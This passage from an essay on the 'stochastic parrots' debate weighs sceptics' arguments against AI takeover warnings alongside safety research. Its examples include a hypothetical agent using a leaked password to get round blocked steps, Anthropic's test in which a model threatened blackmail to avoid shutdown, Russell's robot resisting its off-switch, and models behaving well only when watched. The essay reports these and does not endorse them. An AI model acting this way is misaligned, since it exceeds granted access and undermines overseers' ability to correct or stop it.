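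The model's training text includes many programmers who got round an error without asking anyone. Suppose that at 3% of blocked steps the model does likewise, and writes a command using a password that somebody left in a settings file. The scaffold runs this command like any other. If a run contains 20 blocked steps, and what happens at one doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one unauthorised act is

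1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

About 46% of runs will therefore include such an act, compared with 14% if there were five blocked steps and 95% if there were a hundred. A tester who looked at single steps would see the model behave properly 97% of the time.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. The 3% might instead come from a few unusual jobs in which the model gets round every block it meets. Then only 3% of runs would contain an unauthorised act, though each of those would contain 20. Both cases average 0.6 unauthorised acts per run, but the company would need different precautions.

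This calculation doesn't depend on whether the model understands what a password is. It also doesn't depend on the model having a goal, since a 3% failure rate could be a string of unrelated slips. To find out whether it has one, a tester could delete the password and watch what the model does next. If it asks the administrator, the password was probably just a likely way to continue the text. If it tries an old backup account, and then tries copying the records through a third machine, its behaviour is directed at finishing the job by any available means, when the company wanted it finished only by acceptable ones.

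Behavioural tests for goals are hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two reasons. An agent that keeps missing a target may be steering towards it but unable to reach it, and an agent with a harmful internal goal might behave well during a test because this helps it achieve that goal later. The study therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal activity. Its agent coped with changes that did not affect a task's difficulty, and with tasks that involved intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, which suggests that it did steer towards goals but was easily diverted.

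### Role-play

The best argument that language models have no goals comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) by Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London and DeepMind. Shanahan asks readers to distinguish the "bare-bones" model from the system around it. Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a simple chatbot, and both answer Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to find out, and could check his answer in an atlas. The model inside the chatbot has only continued a script in which "Burundi" was a likely next word.

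Shanahan considers it a serious mistake to equate knowing which word comes next with knowing a fact. A model can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "Twinkle, twinkle, little" does not state a fact. He agrees with Bender and Koller that a simple chatbot has no communicative intent.

But chatbots do sometimes talk as if they had plans. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened one user with blackmail and declared its love for another. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains such cases by describing the model as a simulator and the speaker in a conversation as a character it produces. The model's input begins with a description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character might. If the conversation starts to resemble a love story or a film about a rogue computer,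 the model may instead imitate the many rejected lovers and rogue computers in its training text.

"Role-Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot differs from a person. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of one may have chosen nothing, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. The paper argues that the model keeps many possible characters open in the same way. It calls this "role-play all the way down", because none of the characters is the model's true self and the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

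This is a strong reply to anyone who takes a chatbot's threat as a sign of a hidden agenda. A model that was only continuing a familiar story would also produce threatening text, so the text alone is weak evidence of anything more.

Shanahan and colleagues warn in their conclusion against taking too much comfort from their account, which does not answer worries about what such a system might do. If a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account, its character's actions have real effects. Someone who has lost money to a fraud will not care that the fraudster was only a role. They add that a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. Their view supports step 4 for the model itself and rejects step 5.

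The account also described language models before any training on human ratings. Shanahan and colleagues were unsure whether the distinction between simulator and character would still hold after that training, and they cited an experiment in which some forms of it made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. More recent work often describes later training as selecting one character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a view in which a model first learns a range of characters, and developers then pick out and refine "the Assistant", which has particular goals, beliefs and values. A character that developers have trained into the parameters is much more stable than an object in a guessing game.

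The guessing game is also dated because many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and scaffolds often store an agent's notes between steps. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes. A plan in an agent's notes can guide hundreds of later actions, even if the model would have written a different plan on another run.

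In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets having given the impression that language models are "just" next-token predictors in any deep sense. He doesn't hold that view, and explains that he was discussing how people should use words. He thinks "belief" belongs with creatures that go and find things out, whereas a simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water. The word fits better as a system gains vision, tools and eventually a body. On this view, the case against ascribing beliefs to language models gets weaker as developers let them do more, and a mistaken goal could then also do more damage.

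### Do models act on beliefs?

Researchers have begun to test whether anything inside a language model functions as a belief. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, February 2026) describes experiments in which two answers compete. The researchers might tell a model that, according to an encyclopaedia, the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and the researchers measure which city is represented more strongly in its internal activity as it reasons.

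To do this, they copy a piece of the activity into a second run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model starts writing about Paris, the activity counts as containing Paris. They define the dominance of a belief b during a stretch of reasoning g as

BD(g, b) = the share of the sampled points in g at which b can be read out

They then subtract the figure for the false answer from the figure for the true one. A positive result means the true answer is stronger.

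With no misleading claim in the input, the median difference was 0.45 for Google's Gemma-3 27B and 0.61 for Meta's Llama-3.3 70B. When the input stated the false answer as fact, the difference fell to −0.35 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence had a much smaller effect. The effect also depended on the source. Gemma's figure was −0.40 when the false claim came from an encyclopaedia and −0.22 when it came from an anonymous Reddit post.

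The researchers also strengthened the losing answer inside the model while it was reasoning. This moved the final choice in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% by chance, so the internal state was helping to cause the answer.

"Success" here is a weak standard, because the model only had to shift towards the other answer, even if it didn't switch to it. The "action" in the study is just a final answer to a question, so "agency" has a much narrower meaning than in arguments about AI acting against people. Shanahan could add that the model never checked anything against the world, since the encyclopaedia and the Reddit post were both phrases in its input. Still, these results are hard to describe without something like belief, at least in Dennett's undemanding sense.

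Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closer to applying Dennett's own test, which is whether ascribing beliefs helps predict behaviour. They find that ascribing beliefs does help for highly capable models, and that a model's outputs generally become more predictable in this way as capability increases. They also study how far models follow the payoffs an experimenter tells them to pursue.

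Dennett's method requires attributing desires as well as beliefs, and in these experiments the desires come from the user who asks the question or the experimenter who sets the payoffs. The studies are evidence that models can use information to pursue an aim someone gives them, but they don't show models forming aims of their own.

What a model does may also differ from what it represents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines this in a simple grid world by altering an agent's written reasoning or internal activity and checking whether its choice of action changes. The gap matters for the blocked steps in the invented example, because a model might represent quite accurately that a password is off limits and still write the command that uses it, in which case better understanding would not prevent the problem.

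### Who is responsible?

Critics in AI ethics also object that calling AI systems agents hides the people responsible. If "the AI" refused someone a loan, nobody has to ask who bought the program or who decided that no human would check it. Freire and colleagues point out that even grammar contributes to this, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

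The computer scientist Arthur Samuel made this objection in *Science* in 1960. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Courts and tribunals have tended to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the airline's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

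People do seem to be responsible for what a system does, but that doesn't tell us what it will do. A dog's owner is responsible if it bites someone, even though the dog was pursuing its own aim. Samuel's claim was stronger, since he thought the programmer had specified the machine's aims in advance. This was reasonable when programmers wrote out a machine's rules, but it fits language models poorly, because developers choose the data and the training but don't write the resulting behaviour.

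Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives and conditions of use still depend on human decisions. The term is useful because it acknowledges the role people play. But it leaves out the systems that agentic risk is about, which don't pursue the goals people gave them.

In the invented example, somebody left a password in a settings file, somebody wrote a scaffold that runs any command, and a developer sold a model that sometimes gets around a block. Saying "the agent broke in" leaves out all of them. Yet none of them told the model to use the password, and they could not have learned from their own intentions that it would do so at 3% of blocked steps without testing it.

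## How did sceptics use these descriptions against warnings of AI takeover?

Sceptics have given four main reasons for dismissing warnings that AI systems might take control from people, and only one relies heavily on the image of a parrot. Writers often give several in a single paragraph, which makes it hard to see that each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Does it need the parrot description? |
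|---|---|
| Language models have no minds or goals | Yes, or another argument to the same effect |
| Present harms deserve the attention | No |
| Talk of AI agents shifts blame away from companies | No |
| Talk of doom is marketing | Partly, because calling a warning exaggerated assumes that the products are weak |

There would be no agentic risk if neither language models nor the systems people build from them could have goals. The claims about harm, blame and marketing, however, could all be true even if people were losing control of the technology.

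### A chatbot that seemed to feel

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could feel. Google said it had investigated his claims and found them baseless. It put him on paid leave for leaking confidential information and for actions such as trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot.

Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers who rarely agreed with one another all thought Lemoine was wrong to call LaMDA sentient. Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts" and wrote that LaMDA's language "doesn't actually mean anything at all". He was not surprised that LaMDA could imitate human dialogue, because it had learned from transcripts of it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears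 a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

Lemoine's critics had good reason to say that fluent conversation is poor evidence of feeling. In the 1960s, a very simple program called ELIZA, which mostly turned people's statements back into questions, convinced some of its users that it understood them. But Lemoine's claim was about sentience, and a system can pursue goals without it, as a chess engine does when it plays to win. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, complained that people were conflating creativity, intelligence and consciousness, which he considered distinct. Anyone who later used the replies to Lemoine as evidence that language models cannot pursue goals was making a similar mistake.

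Gebru and Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, saw the affair as confirmation of what they had written. In *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (2022), they recalled their warning that people would read intentions into humanlike text. They also objected, on grounds unrelated to how the models work, that calling a product sentient makes any wrongdoing seem to be the work of an independent being, when a company made the product and regulators can hold that company to account.

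Researchers who had agreed about LaMDA disagreed about this question of responsibility. A few months earlier, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted that large networks might be "slightly conscious". Brundage said he did not think OpenAI's statements had contributed to the confusion. Bender replied sarcastically that a company claiming to approach general intelligence by building bigger language models apparently had no effect on what people believed about chatbots.

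### The letter that cited the parrots paper

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. It begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The supporting footnote lists its sources alphabetically, starting with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

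The letter asks whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses machine-written propaganda at length but doesn't discuss nonhuman minds.

Mitchell and her co-authors objected to the letter, which had cited Stochastic Parrots. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, replied that citing someone meant claiming only that they endorsed that one sentence.

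This is a reasonable standard, but the citation doesn't meet it. The sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, while the paper is about language models, which its authors say understand nothing. The paper does support the weaker claim that some AI systems pose serious risks to society. A reader who glanced at the footnote would have thought that Bender and Gebru feared superintelligent machines.

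On 31 March the four listed authors published a statement through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, and said they had proposed these in 2021. But they thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", which directed attention to the risks of "imagined 'powerful digital minds'" (the inner quotation is from the letter). The dangers they listed instead, reproduced in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, were exploited workers and stolen data, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

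Much of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* does not depend on what language models are. It attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", which would be just as true if the systems understood language. Its authors also attacked longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* reports that they called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. But people can worry about losing control of AI within their own lifetimes without caring about the distant future.

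The word "imagined" relies on the parrot description. It was a fair criticism of the letter's language in 2023, when nobody had shown that GPT-4 was a mind of any kind. But the proposed pause applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so its supporters could have agreed that GPT-4 was a parrot and still wanted to know what would come next.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, objected on different grounds. Her research suggested that current AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war by influencing people's decisions, and she told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the letter, saying it is sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating.

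### More restraint, from people who rejected the pause

Unlike the parrots authors, some critics who rejected the pause letter wanted developers to carry on. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the pause "a terrible idea", as Fortune (2023) reported, because new applications were helping people in education and health care. He added that only governments could enforce a pause, and that halting technologies they did not understand would be bad policy.

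Bender, Mitchell and their co-authors wanted more restraint than the letter asked for. They wrote that the race to build ever larger systems was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". In their 2021 paper, they had already told developers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document. A company that followed this rule probably could not have trained GPT-4 or its successor. The paper also called work on synthetic human behaviour a "bright line". Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, credits Mitchell with that passage and says such work went ahead anyway and the foreseeable harms followed.

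Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He reasoned that living things have motives because evolution made them compete to survive, whereas a computer program is not alive and will no more develop a will of its own than a toaster will. He therefore considered it a category error to fear that AI would decide to kill people.

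Andreessen's essay comes closer than anything the "Stochastic Parrots" authors wrote to the full argument from "no understanding" to "no danger". It also has the weakness described earlier, since a chess engine isn't alive either, but it can still beat people. His point about evolution does show that intelligence alone is no reason to expect a program to have a survival instinct. But language models learn from text written by people, much of it about getting what they wanted, so the models may behave like evolved creatures even though they didn't evolve.

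He also said that companies should build AI as fast and aggressively as they could. He thought fears about job losses and inequality were mistaken too, and that efforts to control hate speech and misinformation would lead to censorship. He did take seriously the use of AI by criminals and hostile states, but thought existing laws and better defensive AI could handle it. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors would reject nearly all of this. People can use the claim that AI is only a machine to argue either that companies should answer for what it does or that regulators should leave companies alone.

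### Harms that have already happened

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 people in signing a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, also signed (Goudarzi, 2023). That August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

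Sceptics argued that language models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to giant Magic 8 Balls, toys that give a random answer to a question when shaken. They called the idea that machines would go rogue and destroy humanity a fantasy, and said its believers relied on junk science. As an example of such science, they cited OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems not found in their training data. They wrote that nobody could check this because the company would not release or even describe the data.

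This was a sound objection to OpenAI's secrecy but a weaker one to the claim itself, since researchers can invent new problems after a model has finished training. Zimmerman and colleagues later did so with their invented languages, and some models, unlike a Magic 8 Ball, followed rules that could not have been in their training data.

Bender and Hanna's case for attending to present harms doesn't depend on the comparison, however. They develop it most fully in *The AI Con* (2025), beginning with a forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. The book contrasts these numbers with the experience of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in January 2020 after software searched 49 million photographs and matched his driving licence to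 a video of someone else stealing from a shop. Three years later, after another false match, Porcha Woodruff spent eleven hours in custody while eight months pregnant and began to have contractions.

Two of the book's examples, facial recognition software and apps that make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, are not language models. The harms they cause would be just as serious if language models turned out to understand everything they read.

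The argument instead depends on attention being limited and on talk of takeover drawing it away from people like Williams and Woodruff. The book calls p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios", but it is hard to show that the ruse works. By Bender's later account, Schumer devoted one of his nine forums entirely to this kind of risk, which left eight for other subjects.

Bender and Hanna are right that p(doom) estimates do not come from data. When informed guests in the same room give answers between 0 and 90%, they are not deriving those numbers from the same evidence. But not knowing the probability doesn't make it zero. Policymakers routinely take precautions against disasters they think have a 1% chance of happening.

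Another version of the argument is about forecasting. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that uncertainty grows so fast with distance that planning for remote scenarios is impractical, and that discussing real problems is more constructive. It was co-written by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president whom Gebru and Mitchell had criticised for describing LaMDA as an "artificial cerebral cortex". He had a very high opinion of language models and still dismissed the extinction warnings, so people can dismiss them without thinking of the models as parrots. The forecasting argument is strongest against scenarios set decades ahead. It has become less useful as the events have moved closer, and the agent break-ins of summer 2026 were already a present harm.

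Others refused to choose between present harms and uncertain future hazards. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, belonged to a working group which held that both "warrant urgent attention", as VentureBeat reported. Some measures would help with both. An outside audit, for example, could check a company's model for racial bias and for attempts to evade oversight.

### Does doom sell?

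Bender has long argued that warnings of AI catastrophe serve as advertising for AI. She called the pause letter a "hot mess". Part of her reasoning, as Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* summarised it, was that such warnings make AI companies seem much more powerful than they are. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

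Andreessen made a related accusation from the other side. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's account of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which sincere believers campaigned for laws against selling alcohol and smugglers profited from those laws. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the people who honestly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope regulation will protect them from smaller competitors.

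Companies gain from seeming powerful, and it is reasonable to be suspicious when an executive warns of extinction while continuing to build the next model. But the warning may still be true. To show that it exaggerates what the products can do, critics need separate evidence that the products are weak, and they often use the phrase "stochastic parrot" as that evidence.

The marketing explanation also fits only some of the people who gave the warnings. Karnofsky was debating dangerous AI with the Singularity Institute in 2012, before anyone had a large language model to sell. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. He may have had mixed motives, but he was no longer selling Google's products.

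Some of these critics' concerns have a better argument behind them than the one about marketing. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses Gebru and Émile Torres's claim that the pursuit of general intelligence grew out of several overlapping movements, including longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. This history may help explain why funders backed some projects and neglected others, but we cannot infer from it whether a machine built for bad reasons will do as people ask.

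### A minister made of software

Gebru and Mitchell's complaint about LaMDA became a larger theory of blame. Bender's encyclopedia article draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 identified several ways computers make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Many people contribute to a system, software licences deny liability, people accept bugs as normal, and the computer is the most obvious thing to blame. Sometimes a company blames a person instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the safety driver in a self-driving car a "moral crumple zone", because the driver protects the firm that designed the system by taking the blame for a crash.

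Bender's best example is from Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions about public contracts, supposedly to prevent corruption. Bender argues that if these decisions are purely mechanical, officials could simply automate them. If they require judgment, which is far more likely, elected politicians are avoiding a duty that voters gave them.

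The argument about blame is convincing whatever Diella is, so it doesn't depend on the parrot description. Politicians could avoid the same duty by drawing lots, or by handing the decision to a machine with excellent judgment, which voters still couldn't remove from office.

AI safety researchers can agree with all of this. The pause letter itself called for "liability for AI-caused harm". The person or company paying the damages would be one of those who deployed the AI, though a critic may object that the letter's wording leaves them out.

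### Text extruders hooked up to software

By 2026 people warning about loss of control were mostly talking about agents. In April Senator Bernie Sanders, a well-known critic of large corporations, held an event on "the existential threat of AI" with Tegmark, the machine learning researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from the event and criticised them with a guest who works on technology policy.

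Maréchal objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Everyone who discusses nuclear weapons knows that people decide how many to build and when to use them, she said, whereas Sanders's panel attributed all the agency to an imaginary future being and ignored those who build and profit from it. The difference is real, but it supports the panel's concern at least as well as hers. People worry about AI agents because companies build them to choose their own next steps, which a bomb never does.

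Krueger said that the worry about losing control of AI was about autonomous agents, not chatbots. Maréchal joked that Krueger had moved the goalposts. Bender then made the most direct use of the parrot description against a warning about agents, describing them as "synthetic text extruding machines that you hooked up to other software" and saying that this results in "random actions" in the world.

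Most of Bender's description is accurate. A scaffold does connect a text generator to other software, and Hanna was right to add that much depends on how much control people hand over. But the word "random" is wrong. A program that issued random commands could not move a company's records to a new server or fix a fault in its code, and agents regularly do such jobs. Sampled tokens can still produce a reliable result. If agents did act at random, connecting them to anything important would be extremely dangerous, so Bender's description would not make them safe.

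The hosts gave a similar answer to Tegmark's most dramatic story. In a test by Anthropic, a model that was due to be shut down at five o'clock found evidence in company emails that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Bender called this "interactive fiction" that Anthropic had written together with its model Claude. She was right that the company, the executive and the affair were invented, which Anthropic had never hidden, and this is a good reason not to describe the test as a real office incident. But Shanahan and colleagues had already pointed out that a model playing a role has real effects when it can send real emails. In February, Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, had similarly called the excitement over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "pure 'AI' hype".

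The sceptics were less successful on questions of fact. Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna rejected this and asked for evidence, but AI does now write most of the code at these companies. The podcast also discussed SWE-bench, a test based on real programming problems, on which the best score had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Hanna objected that such tests are weak evidence of how models perform at real work, and Bender that the answers might have been in the training data. These are good reasons to distrust a score, but they don't explain how the models came to write working software for the companies that make them.

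### Marcus: an unreliable machine is a reason to worry

Some people thought poorly of language models and still worried about the risks of AI. Gary Marcus, with Ernest Davis, had mocked GPT-3 for writing that a glass of juice killed the person who drank it, and in 2022 he called LaMDA's language meaningless. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

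Marcus explained himself that month in an essay titled *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Marcus wrote that he was worried about mediocre AI that was unreliable and widely deployed, and not immediately about AGI. In May, sitting beside OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, he told a Senate committee that companies should have to pass a safety review before releasing such systems to the public, much as drug companies do.

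This reverses Andreessen's reasoning. If a program doesn't reliably understand its instructions, people have more reason to keep it away from email accounts, laboratories and power stations. Marcus mostly feared misuse and malfunction rather than a machine with its own aims. But the two worries are related, because an agent with a poor grasp of what people want can end up pursuing something else.

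### LeCun: language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has dismissed fears of takeover more often than almost any other researcher of his standing. PC Gamer reported that someone forged his signature on the pause letter. His views only partly match the parrot description. He thinks language models have a shallow understanding of the physical world and cannot really plan, but he attributes these limits to how the models work, not to a general gap between form and meaning.

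One of his arguments was a short calculation. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and that the model can never find its way back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making an answer unacceptable, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being acceptable, and one of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance. If this were right, language models could never carry out long plans, including dangerous ones.

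LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumes that errors are permanent. A model that reasons in writing can find and correct a mistake, and an agent that runs a faulty command receives an error message. Agents now complete programming jobs that involve many thousands of tokens, which would be practically impossible if his assumptions held.

His other argument applies to every kind of AI. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, so a machine would have that urge only if somebody built it in.

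In an online debate that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a machine needs no such urge. His example was a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and there is a probability p that a person will switch the robot off before it returns. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it can stop the person from using the switch, its expected reward is 1. However small p is, a robot that maximises its reward will stop the person from switching it off, solely to get the coffee.

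LeCun replied that competent designers would add a term to the objective to forbid this. If interfering with the person costs the robot c, it will interfere only when

p > c

A large enough penalty therefore solves this particular problem. Russell worried that designers would have to think of every such problem and set every penalty correctly, for machines much cleverer than the robot. LeCun expected designers to find and correct mistakes as they went along, as engineers do with aircraft. They disagreed about engineering, and neither argument depends on whether the robot understands the word "coffee".

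LeCun's low opinion of language models also gives little reason to think that the systems he hopes will replace them would be safe. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses those that best satisfy its built-in objectives. Karnofsky would have called this an agent. LeCun thinks designers can keep it safe by giving it objectives it cannot change. That is the claim he needs to defend, because the system will not have the shortcomings of language models.

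### Libraries, markets and electricity

Two academic articles from 2025 describe AI as a tool more carefully than the parrot metaphor does. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans objected to treating large models as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered.

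The price of wheat condenses what thousands of farmers, millers and bakers know about harvests and demand, and a baker can act on it without knowing any of those people. The price itself has no beliefs or desires. Farrell and his co-authors argue that a language model similarly condenses an enormous quantity of human writing into a form that people can consult.

This description is more generous than "stochastic parrot" because it explains why the output is so often useful. It also avoids the dispute about meaning, since the people who wrote the text meant something by it. Farrell and his co-authors did not rule out future AI systems that are more like agents, but they thought people should keep questions about such systems separate from questions about language models. This has become much harder now that companies build agents out of language models.

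Comparing language models to markets is not entirely reassuring, because a cultural technology can be very difficult to control even if it understands nothing. Nobody thinks a market has a mind, yet markets can keep pushing towards results that almost none of the participants want, such as an overfished sea. Farrell and Shalizi made a similar point themselves in 2023, when they compared language models to the "monsters" people already live with, meaning markets and bureaucracies.

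The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They expected AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, but did not claim that it lacks understanding.

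Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against takeover on the difference between capability and power. They argue that even a very capable AI system can do only what people let it do, and that businesses have good reasons to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally, like the imaginary one that turns the whole world into paper clips, would fail at a modest job long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also recommend familiar precautions, such as giving each program only the access it needs and monitoring what it does.

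This is the best of the sceptical arguments, since it addresses what systems do and what could stop them. AI safety researchers have two main replies. First, a system might behave well in minor jobs because it can tell that people are watching, which would make its good record misleading. Second, competition can lead companies to hand over access too soon. The break-ins of 2026 are a further difficulty for the argument, because they happened during testing, before the gradual introduction that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on had begun.

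They have been unusually willing to say when their view would stop applying. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon escape human control. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, that a system able to do practically all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years, and that nobody has yet solved how to align AI with human intentions.

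### Doctorow and the word-guessing machine

The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow brought several of these arguments to a large audience. He gave a lecture at the University of Washington in December 2025, published it on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, and followed it with a book on the same theme in June 2026. In his terms, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist one, such as a warehouse worker who must keep up with software's pace, or a programmer who spends all day checking AI-written code and takes the blame for any errors that get through.

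This argument is about power at work and would apply to any machine, but Doctorow also uses how language models work to dismiss warnings of catastrophe. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, quotes him as saying that "all it does is calculate the most probable word to go next", and accuses him of misunderstanding what AI is and where it is going. In the book, Doctorow calls a language model a word-guessing app and compares hoping that more computing power will produce superintelligence to hoping that a mare will give birth to a locomotive.

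Doctorow's comparison assumes what it needs to prove. We know that breeding horses never produces a locomotive, but we don't have similar knowledge about language models. Their record so far suggests that larger models can gain new abilities, since GPT-3 could do sums that its smaller predecessors could not. Doctorow also writes as if a machine would have to be conscious to be dangerous. He would probably not say the same of corporations, whose effects on people he has spent much of his career describing.

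His reverse centaurs may fit the case for concern. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their institutions without a sudden rebellion by machines. Companies and governments would hand them one task after another because each step saved money, until human workers and voters had little influence left. An office full of people who approve a machine's decisions without time to read them would be an early stage of this process.

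Doctorow has also quarrelled with other critics of AI. In a February 2026 post he described using a language model on his own computer to catch typing errors, and accused people who reject every such use of "purity culture". Hähnel (2026) quotes the passage in *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*. Bender replied that Doctorow had misrepresented critics like her and so undermined their work. She also complained that he had lumped together all uses of language models, when Māori speakers, for example, had built their own transcription system that includes a language model, without exploiting anyone, and better language models had long ago improved spell checking.

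Bender has rightly objected to people who report her as saying that a language model is "just" a stochastic parrot, because "just" ranks the model on a scale she never proposed. Doctorow's phrase "all it does" has the same fault. Bender doesn't think that language models are worthless or that all of them do harm.

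## How did AI safety researchers use them?

Bender names an email from Stuart Russell, a researcher who thinks advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, as a direct inspiration for the phrase "stochastic parrots". Russell had argued with LeCun about the coffee-fetching robot a year before he wrote the email in September 2020. In it, he praised Bender and Koller's octopus paper and mocked "randomized parrots". Bender and her co-authors submitted "Stochastic Parrots" within weeks.

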